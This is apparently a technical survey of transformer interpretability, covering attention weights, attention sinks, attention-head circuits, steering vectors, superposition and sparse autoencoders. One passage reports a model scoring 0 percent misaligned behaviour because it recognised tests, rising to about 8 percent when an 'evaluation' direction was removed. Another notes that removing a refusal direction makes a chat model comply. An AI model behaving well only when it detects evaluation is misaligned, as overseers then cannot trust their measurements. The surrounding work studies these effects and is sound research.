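Words also keep mixing from layer to layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT with a gradient-based method. A token's share in the vector at its own position shrank with every layer, although the token usually remained the largest single contributor. Most of the rest came from nearby words. A heat map from a late layer therefore shows weights between mixtures of words, even though it labels the mixtures with the original words. Adding up the weights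 at one position over several layers has the same flaw, because the position may hold a different mixture in each layer.

### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2, and weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) also give 2. A heat map of the first set would highlight the two outer tokens, while a heat map of the second would highlight the middle one.

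These alternatives all differ from one another by a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding such a multiple to the weights keeps their sum at 1, because the entries of (1, −2, 1) add up to zero. It also leaves the output unchanged, because 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0.

In a real head, each value is a vector with d entries. A change to the weights has to satisfy d equations to leave the output unchanged, and one more to keep the total at 1. There are n weights for n tokens, so such a change always exists if n is greater than d + 1. Because softmax makes every weight positive, a small enough change keeps them all positive. In BERT, d is 64, so the weights stop being unique at 66 tokens. With 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent ways to change a position's weights without affecting the head's output. The rest of the network then receives the same input, so the final prediction is exactly the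 same, whereas Jain and Wallace's alternatives only had to keep it nearly the same.

The theorem is about inferring weights from an output, which is unnecessary because the model's actual weights are available. Those weights also describe how the output responds to each value when the weights are held fixed. If the middle value in the example changes from 2 to 5, the output rises to 4.4 with weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) but only to 2.6 with (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). So the two heads depend on their inputs differently, even though they give the same output for the original values. The theorem does rule out the simpler argument that the model made its prediction because the head attended to the middle token, and would have made a different one otherwise.

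### Could the model produce the other weights?

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raised an objection much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. A head can't produce arbitrary attention weights, because it computes them from queries and keys. If each query and key has 64 entries, the table of scores for all pairs of tokens has a rank of at most 64, so every row is a linear combination of the same 64 or fewer rows. Brunner and colleagues had not checked whether their alternative weights met this condition.

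Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer on film reviews, then constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each of a number of reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because they would all have required tables with a rank above 64. But the researchers generated the alternatives at random, so failing to find a valid one doesn't prove that none exists. They still thought attention weights were prone to being non-unique, though less so than the earlier proof suggested.

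To fix this, they changed the architecture. They made the value vectors as long as the full token vectors, 512 entries instead of 64, and added the outputs of the heads together instead of joining them end to end. In principle, this makes the weights unique for inputs of up to 512 tokens. In a trained model, they were unique only up to about 380 tokens, because the value vectors of longer texts were no longer fully independent. On ten text classification tasks, the new design's accuracy was mostly similar to or better than the ordinary design's, though it also had more parameters. The models had only one layer, so the effect on a large language model is unknown.

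Other researchers have kept the model unchanged and corrected the weights afterwards. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, every set of weights that gives 2 has the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative.

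Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose a version called efficient attention, whose entries do add up to 1. In the example, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for all the weightings that give 2. They also offer a proof that its entries are never negative, but in the same small head, weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) turn into about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09). In their experiments with the LSTM set-up from the 2019 debate, replacing the original weights with efficient attention hardly changed the predictions. The efficient weights tended to be close to uniform, which may be why equal weights had worked so well on some of these tasks.

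Both corrections depend only on the head's output and the values, so they can't distinguish a head that drew mostly on the middle token from one that drew mostly on the outer two, which is the distinction most people want a heat map to show. They are more useful for finding large weights that have no effect. Earlier researchers had noticed that heads in BERT's middle layers give a lot of weight to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a sentence. Brunner and colleagues found that this peak disappears in effective attention.

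### Attention sinks

The separator is an attention sink, meaning it gets large weights whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes sinks in nearly every kind of transformer. In widely used models, including Meta's LLaMA language models, the first token can get the largest weight in 98 percent of the heads.

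The usual explanation starts from softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is relevant. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes and is at a position without one. It should add nothing to the residual stream there, but if it spread its weights evenly over the preceding words, it would add the average of their value vectors, which would be noise. So during training the head learns to give one token a value vector close to zero, and to place nearly all its weight on that token whenever it should add nothing.

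For instance, if a starting token has a score of 8 and each of four words has a score of 0, softmax gives the starting token a weight of 0.9987 and each word about 0.0003. If the starting token's value vector is almost zero, the head's output is almost zero too. A heat map of the weights would show the starting token as by far the most important input, although it contributed almost nothing. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would correct this particular mistake.

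*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads of this kind from earlier research. One, in Google's Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the starting token. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on code but puts its weight on the first token on Wikipedia text.

Wu and colleagues trace sinks to the causal mask, which may help to explain why language models favour the first token. But BERT and standard vision transformers have no such mask, and Su and colleagues report that vision transformers use patches of background as sinks. A heat map over a photograph can therefore highlight empty sky simply because some heads attend there when they have no useful information to add.

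### Are sinks necessary?

Ran-Milo proved that softmax attention needs a sink in some cases. In his task, each sequence begins with a starting token and contains one trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the starting token, and at every other position it must output zero. A single attention layer can make its error on this task arbitrarily small only if its weight on the starting token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger.

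The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the head puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens at positions where its output must be zero. Those tokens' values must then be close to zero, or they would affect the output. But the head uses the same values at the trigger, where it must output the tokens' average, and it can't do that if they are all close to zero. The weight therefore has to go to the starting token, the only one whose content is never needed for the output.

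For networks with several attention layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink, at one or more positions. Small trained models matched this. In a model with two layers and two heads per layer, every head had a sink, but in a model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head did not.

Ran-Milo also showed that the task itself doesn't require a sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1, so a head can output nothing by giving every token a weight of zero. A model with ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly without putting any weight on the starting token, and models trained this way developed no sinks.

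The theorem covers attention layers on their own and a made-up task, so it doesn't establish how many of the sinks in a large language model are necessary. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) investigated this by training 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varying the design. The standard model had a sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, of 46.0 percent. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 10.1.

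Training the model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context reduced the sink ratio to 13.0 percent without changing perplexity. Requiring at least 2,048 tokens, and extending the maximum from 4,096 to 6,144, lowered the ratio to 5.8 percent with a perplexity of 10.0. These models still used softmax, so most of the sinks in the standard model were not essential for predicting text. Sun and colleagues think sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by discarding weight that would otherwise go to distant ones.

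The first token is a suitable attention sink because its vector ends up nearly the same whatever the word is, so heads can easily learn to find it. The token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers always process it in much the same way. In the models analysed, early feed-forward layers then raise a few entries of its vector to extreme values, and rescaling makes the other entries negligible. This increase happened for more than 98 percent of the vocabulary when a token came first. The sink doesn't require these extreme values, since an additional rescaling step cut the largest from 3,818 to 520 while the sink ratio stayed at 44.7 percent.

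### Removing sinks

Adding a gate, a learned factor that can reduce a head's output to almost nothing, worked best in these experiments. Giving each head its own gate, computed from the current vector, lowered the sink ratio to 6.4 percent. Giving each entry of the output its own gate lowered it to 4.5 percent. Perplexity stayed at 10.1 and 10.0, respectively. A single gate shared by all the heads lowered the ratio only to 31.2 percent, and gates that didn't depend on the input left it above 40 percent. This supports the view that the model uses sinks as a substitute for gates and stops doing so once gates are added.

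Other designers have changed softmax itself. Sun and colleagues list versions based on ReLU and on the sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Another version adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ))

If five tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.2, for a total of 1. The modified version gives them a total of 0.03, so the head can contribute almost nothing without a sink.

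Removing sinks doesn't necessarily make a heat map faithful. Vectors in later layers still mix information from several words, and different attention weights can still produce the same output. A gate also adds a new way to misread the weights, because a head may focus sharply on an interesting word while its gate is closed and nothing reaches the residual stream. Sun and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, but didn't test whether the attention weights had become better explanations.

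### Comparing explanations with random words

Recent tests compare attention-based explanations with chance. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20 percent of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so 50 percent is no better than chance.

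In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79 percent, of the prediction, which is a higher share than for 92 percent of the random selections.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, for a total of 56 combinations. The explanation did worse than random in 18 of them, 4 using attention and 14 using gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Most of these shortfalls were small, with 16 of the 18 win rates between 40 and 50 percent. A win rate near 50 percent may also mean that the prediction depended a little on many words, so no small selection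 of them mattered much more than another.

These figures weaken one part of the case against attention. Jain and Wallace treated attention's disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention, but if gradients are often the less faithful of the two, that evidence is weak. The models behind these figures are very different from Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, so the figures don't settle whether attention or gradients were more faithful in the BiLSTMs.

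The results also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed words. Deleting four fifths of a text leaves text unlike what the model normally processes, so they repeated the test, replacing the words with ones from other examples instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 percent. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3 to 91.8 percent. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence dataset, both methods gave almost the same win rate, about 77 percent. In 5 of the 28 combinations that involved attention, changing the method moved the win rate across 55 percent, the threshold they use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both methods and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

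They also checked whether explanations that match human judgement are more faithful. For three of the models, they measured how much the selected words overlapped with the words people had marked as the reason for the right answer. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 for each model. The comparison used a single dataset with about 400 examples per model, which is too few to rule out a weak relationship. People often trust a heat map because it highlights the words a person would have chosen, but this result gives no support for doing so.

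## What do attention heads compute, and why do they attend where they do?

An attention weight measures how much a head drew on a position, but not why it attended there or what it copied. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues split each head into two parts to study these questions separately. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from there.

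### Where to look and what to copy

Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at the position that gathers information, and xⱼ the vector at a position it can draw on. The query is W_Q xᵢ and the key is W_K xⱼ. Leaving out the division by √d, the score before softmax is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The QK circuit is the product W_QᵀW_K, since the two matrices affect the score only through it. Softmax turns the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ, and the head then adds the following to the residual stream:

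output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

W_V produces the values, and W_O, another learned matrix, converts them back to the size of the residual stream. The product of W_V and W_O is the OV circuit.

Suppose the vector at "nurse" contains the features "person", "singular" and "probably a woman", and a head at "that" gives "nurse" a weight of 0.71. The head's QK circuit might respond to "person" while its OV circuit copies "probably a woman". If copying that feature at full weight would raise D by 2, the head adds 0.71 × 2 = 1.42. Another head could respond to the same feature and have an identical heat map but copy only "singular", which would add nothing to D because "she" and "he" are both singular.

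*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of attention. Attention weights are easy to plot, but a value vector is a dense list of numbers whose individual entries need not correspond to anything a person could name.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a case in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Attention in the last layer carried information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and removing one part of that layer's output matrix changed the top prediction to "his". But the layer attended to "princess" because it came just before "lost". The parts of the query and key matrices behind this attention were active on almost every token, as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous word.

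### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence, so after A B ... A, it predicts B. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, credits the discovery to Olsson and colleagues and describes the mechanism as a composition of two heads.

In the sequence A B C A, a head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of that token. The vector at B then contains "the previous token was A", and the vector at C contains "the previous token was B".

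The induction head is in a later layer. Its QK circuit gives a high score when the current token at one position matches the previous token recorded at another. The query at the final A therefore matches the key at B. If the score is 6 at B and 0 at the other three positions, softmax gives B a weight of 0.993. The OV circuit then copies the identity of B, which raises B's logit as the next token.

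In the sequence A B … A, a heat map of an induction head would show the final A attending to B. It attends there because B follows the first A, which gets almost no weight. If we replace the first A with D, the match disappears, although the token B hasn't changed. The mechanism needs two layers because an earlier layer must add information about the preceding token to the vector at B before the induction head computes its key.

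*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reports that induction heads appear suddenly during training, together with a sharp drop in the model's errors. They are an unusually clear case because researchers can state their algorithm in a sentence and check each step.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The indirect-object task, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small in 2022, involves a more complicated mechanism. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", whose correct continuation is "Mary", they described a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The main ones are as follows:

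| Type of head | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Records that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | second "John" | the word after the first "John" | Provides the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | Steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
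| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |

The other two classes are the previous-token heads that induction requires and the backup heads for the name movers.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out which heads used the output of which others. This method changes one head's output and lets the change reach later components only along selected routes, so that effects through other heads don't distort the result. They then tested whether the circuit could do the task alone, whether it left out anything important and whether each head in it was necessary. The tests supported their account but also revealed gaps.

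Later researchers have confirmed parts of this circuit by other means. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) divided all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into simple components, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes another to its output. They didn't use the circuit in training. Components in a duplicate-token head and an induction head were among the strongest inputs to an S-inhibition head, whose output fed the queries of the name movers. Deleting one query component and one key component from the S-inhibition head substantially reduced its attention to the expected position.

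The agreement isn't fully independent, because Cao and colleagues interpreted the components with the 2022 head types in mind. The components were also less specific than the theory requires. For example, one component in the induction head represented "a token after a name", not "the token after John". Chen and colleagues found that very different sets of connections in GPT-2 can complete the same task, so confirming this circuit doesn't show that it is the only one.

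### One score as a sum of feature pairs

The head types describe what each head does on one kind of sentence. To explain a particular attention score, researchers can break it down mathematically. If xᵢ is a sum of feature directions fₘ with strengths aₘ, and xⱼ is a sum of directions gₙ with strengths bₙ, then

score(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gₙ) + remainder

Each term measures how strongly one feature at the query position interacts with one at the key position. The remainder covers biases and anything the features don't capture.

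In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from sparse autoencoders. One prompt began with "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completed with "Sue". Two feature interactions contributed independently to the attention on "Sue". In one, the feature "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key. In the other, the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query matched the same feature in the key.

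Suppose the strengths and interactions give these four terms:

| Query feature | Key feature "token after Mary" (strength 1.5) | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (strength 2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.0 |

The score for "Sue" is 6.6. The first "Mary" in the prompt is also part of an aunt's name but doesn't follow "Mary", so only the right-hand column applies to it and its score is 2.4. Softmax depends on differences between scores, and a difference of 4.2 gives "Sue" about 67 times as much weight as "Mary". The term of 2.0 is the second largest in the table. It helps explain why both words get more weight than a word such as "visiting", but not why "Sue" gets more than "Mary", because it applies equally to both.

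Some terms in the attention score don't depend on a match between a specific query and a specific key. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates the average query and key from what is specific to each token. The product of the average query and a specific key shows which tokens a head favours whatever the current word is, so one would expect an attention sink to appear in this term. In one of the paper's examples, the interactions between specific features were sparse, and one pair's interaction was much stronger than the rest.

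### Induction and checking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues used the simpler prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" to compare the textbook account of induction with what happens in a large model. The heads that copied "Sally" combined two rough rules, one favouring any name and one favouring names of aunts and uncles. In a selected 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" and left the values alone. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

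The earlier step also differed from the textbook account, in which position alone directs this attention. The heads that carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally" responded mainly to a first name in the query and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Kamath and colleagues hadn't yet analysed the influence of position, so it may have contributed too.

Besides fetching information, attention heads can help check whether two pieces of information match. When researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, it output "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it output "No". They found "concordance heads", which attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance heads", which attended from the colour to "banana" when the two didn't match. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to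 "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. There was no clear evidence in either case that the model first computed the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question.

The interventions make these case studies convincing for the prompts tested. But the decomposition applies to scores before softmax, and the method can't automatically identify which features caused competing positions to receive less attention. In another example, a multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a feature for "correct answer", but the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model computed that feature because the inputs from other tokens were hidden in the remainder.

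### Testing for a named feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid sparse autoencoders by starting from a feature they want to test. For each query q, they collect keys k that match it in that feature and keys that don't, keeping other properties the same as far as possible. They then calculate

ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching pairs − average of qkᵀ for non-matching pairs

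Anything the two groups share cancels out, and the main directions in ΔC show where the head represents the feature in its queries and keys.

They applied this to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one task, a prompt listed fruits, animals, vehicles and other items, then asked for one category. In the Llama heads they studied, each of five categories took up a single direction. Swapping the keys' coordinates along these five directions moved much of the attention from, for example, a fruit to an animal. Swapping coordinates along five random directions had much less effect.

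In another task, the model read a list of nine objects in nine labelled boxes and had to say which box held the jam. The heads used both the object's place in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took nine or ten. Swapping either moved some of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the score remained unexplained in both tasks.

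The method can find only features that someone has thought to look for. Lee and colleagues also trained small attention heads on artificial data with known features. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when a head had enough room to represent the features separately, but not when the head had to represent them in overlapping directions.

### One head, different signals

ACC++, a method from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, takes its candidate directions from the head's own weights. Singular value decomposition writes the QK matrix as a sum of simple parts, each pairing one query direction uₖ with one key direction vₖ:

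score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, which takes competition between positions into account. It then removes them, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating the process for the components that wrote the signals gives a circuit for a single prompt.

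These directions have some theoretical support. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied a simplified head that responds to one pair of features. They proved that training aligns the head's main singular directions with that pair, provided that the features are spread evenly through the space. The evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect, because nobody knows those models' true features.

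The ACC++ study compared two versions of the indirect-object task that differ in the order of the names. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct answer is Justin, the first name mentioned. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it is Kelly, the second name mentioned. GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups according to this order.

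Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, took part in both cases but received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head wrote the same signal at "to", and the name mover attended to "Kelly" because the signals at the two words matched. This signal can't pick out "Justin", which comes first in the pair, so in that case the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. "Name mover" therefore correctly describes what the head does in both cases, but not why it attends to the name.

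In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to each language.

A language model generated the descriptions of the signals and another model judged whether they fitted, so Franco and colleagues treat the descriptions as suggestive. ACC++ can also identify a feed-forward layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the layer to produce it.

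### Are heads the right unit?

Researchers have often looked for heads with a single function. *Not All Attention Is Equal* cites a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, which found heads in BERT that linked verbs to their objects or nouns to their determiners with more than 75 percent accuracy. But because a layer adds together the outputs of all its heads, training can spread one function across several heads or lead one head to contribute to many functions.

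*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 small units replaced the 12 heads in each layer. Each unit could write along only one direction, and only 64 could be active at a token. About a quarter of the learned units corresponded to functions spread over several original heads. One unit predicted "you" when that word had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, a form of induction that two of the original heads had shared almost equally.

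In Llama, some units handled parts of arithmetic problems. For "36+62=", three units carried information about the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the three units together identify it.

The replacement separates what heads copy better than it explains why they attend where they do. In Pythia, He and colleagues had every 64 units share query and key matrices, because performance fell when they made these matrices smaller. Most units also stayed inactive, and the replacement didn't reproduce the original layers exactly.

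In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested more directly how much sharing across heads matters in an 18-layer model. They trained one set of attention features that could each combine several heads and another set limited to one head per feature. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. Another experiment suggested that functions also extend across layers, which a layer-by-layer replacement would miss. Jermyn and colleagues presented these results as preliminary.

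Bushnaq and colleagues found that heads share functions in the weights themselves. They divided the weight matrices of their four-layer model into parts that could span all the heads in a layer. In the second layer, one query part and one key part produced attention to recent tokens in most of the heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it strongly. The heads mostly copied different information, so sharing the function may allow the layer to carry more from the previous token than one head could. Even the head that best fitted the label "previous-token head" placed only about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. Other functions were concentrated in fewer heads, such as a part that linked verbs like "is" to an earlier "it" or "there" and worked mainly in one head.

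### Larger models and ordinary text

Evidence from models with billions of parameters supports both copying from repeated text and the sharing of functions between heads. The detailed accounts have been harder to extend to models of that size. In GPT-2 Small, 63 percent of ACC++ signals had an acceptable description, compared with 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. When Cao and colleagues applied the method of Bushnaq and colleagues to one matrix each from Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3-8B, the parts it produced were no more interpretable than expected by chance. The method Cao and colleagues developed did much better on the same matrices, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the tools.

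The indirect-object circuit rests on narrower evidence, since its roles come from sentences that follow a few templates. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) looked at longer texts, sorting the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by type of operation across 100 passages of 2,048 tokens. Attention to the previous token made up 8.1 percent of the total, not counting sinks, and induction, copying and structural operations together made up about a tenth. Almost every head mixed operations, and in the median head the most common one accounted for less than a quarter of the attention. A small share of attention can still decide an output, as induction does when a name is repeated, but a label such as "induction head" leaves out most of what a typical head in this model does.

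## How are concepts encoded in a transformer's activations?

When an attention head copies "probably a woman" from "nurse" to "that", it copies a vector. Many researchers assume that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the residual stream, and that the model expresses more of the concept by moving further in that direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It describes an activation h as a sum of feature directions f with strengths a:

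h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

The architecture gives some reason to expect this, because attention heads and MLP layers read the residual stream through matrix multiplications and add their outputs to it. For the final vector h, one such direction, u_she − u_he, follows from the design. Since D = (u_she − u_he) · h, moving h along this direction raises D, and moving it at right angles leaves D unchanged. In earlier layers, only experiments can show whether a concept has a direction, since MLPs can also respond to more complicated patterns.

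### Probing and steering

A linear probe tests the hypothesis by looking for a direction that separates activations with a property from activations without it. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

Suppose the final vector had only two entries, one for how strongly the text suggests a woman and one for how medical the text is, and u_she − u_he were (1, 0). The second entry would then have no effect on D, but a probe could still classify occupations accurately from that entry alone if most of the stereotypically female occupations in the researchers' list are medical.

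A flexible probe can also learn the answers itself. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed giving every word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A probe that succeeds at this can memorise words, so its success on a real property is weak evidence of how the model organises its information.

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α is a chosen multiplier. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. In the two-entry example, adding (2, 0) raises D by 2 and adding (0, 2) changes nothing, which shows the probe's mistake.

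Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Anthropic used a concept vector when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for alignment. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for "this is an evaluation", computed from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

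Adding a large vector can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the concept, and Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Comparing the result with the effect of random vectors of the same size helps. Even an effect specific to the concept's vector shows only that the direction can influence behaviour, not how much it does so in an ordinary run. Removing a direction the model already uses is a better test of its influence in ordinary runs. For example, if a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply.

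### Five features in two dimensions

If a language model's activation vectors have d entries, there are at most d directions at right angles to one another, but the model needs to represent far more than d concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by using directions that are almost at right angles.

Five features in a plane show how this works. If their directions are 72 degrees apart, like the points of a regular pentagon, neighbours overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the others by cos 144°, or about −0.81. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The readings depend on which features are active, here always with strength 1:

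| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

An MLP neuron can remove small overlaps by subtracting 0.31 from a reading and setting negative results to zero. In the first row, this leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. In the second, it leaves features 1 and 2. In the third, it removes both active features and leaves feature 2, which is inactive.

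Such errors matter little if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.1 percent of inputs, compared with 47 percent if each is active on 30 percent. Extra dimensions also reduce the errors. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so many more features can be active at once before the errors matter.

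In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. Their networks had to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When features were active most of the time, the networks gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, sometimes as pentagons. Without the ReLU they never did so, because nothing removed the overlaps.

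The researchers chose the features, made most of them independent, and trained the network to recover each one separately. The experiments therefore show that training can produce superposition when it is useful, but they don't show that language models rely on it. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that had made the idea persuasive.

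### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features in superposition, its activations mix them together and researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation x with a few of them. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, gives the standard design:

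z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The entries of z are the strengths of the features, the columns of W_dec are their directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance.

The pentagon shows why the second term is necessary. A vector of length 1 along feature 2 also equals 1.62 times feature 1 plus 1.62 times feature 3. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favors the single feature. The penalty can also lead to a wrong answer. If features 1 and 3 really are active together, each at strength 1, the lowest-penalty description is feature 2 at strength 0.62.

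The penalty also makes strengths too small. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the error plus the penalty is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Many researchers therefore use the TopK version, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. *Beyond Black Boxes* uses this version.

Many learned features are easy to describe. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. But a dictionary can contain millions of features, too many for people to examine, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write descriptions and score them.

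### From features to attribution graphs

Researchers build a replacement model to study how active features produce an output, because a list of those features doesn't show this. The replacement model uses sparse features, called transcoder features, in place of the MLP layers. Researchers train these features to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation.

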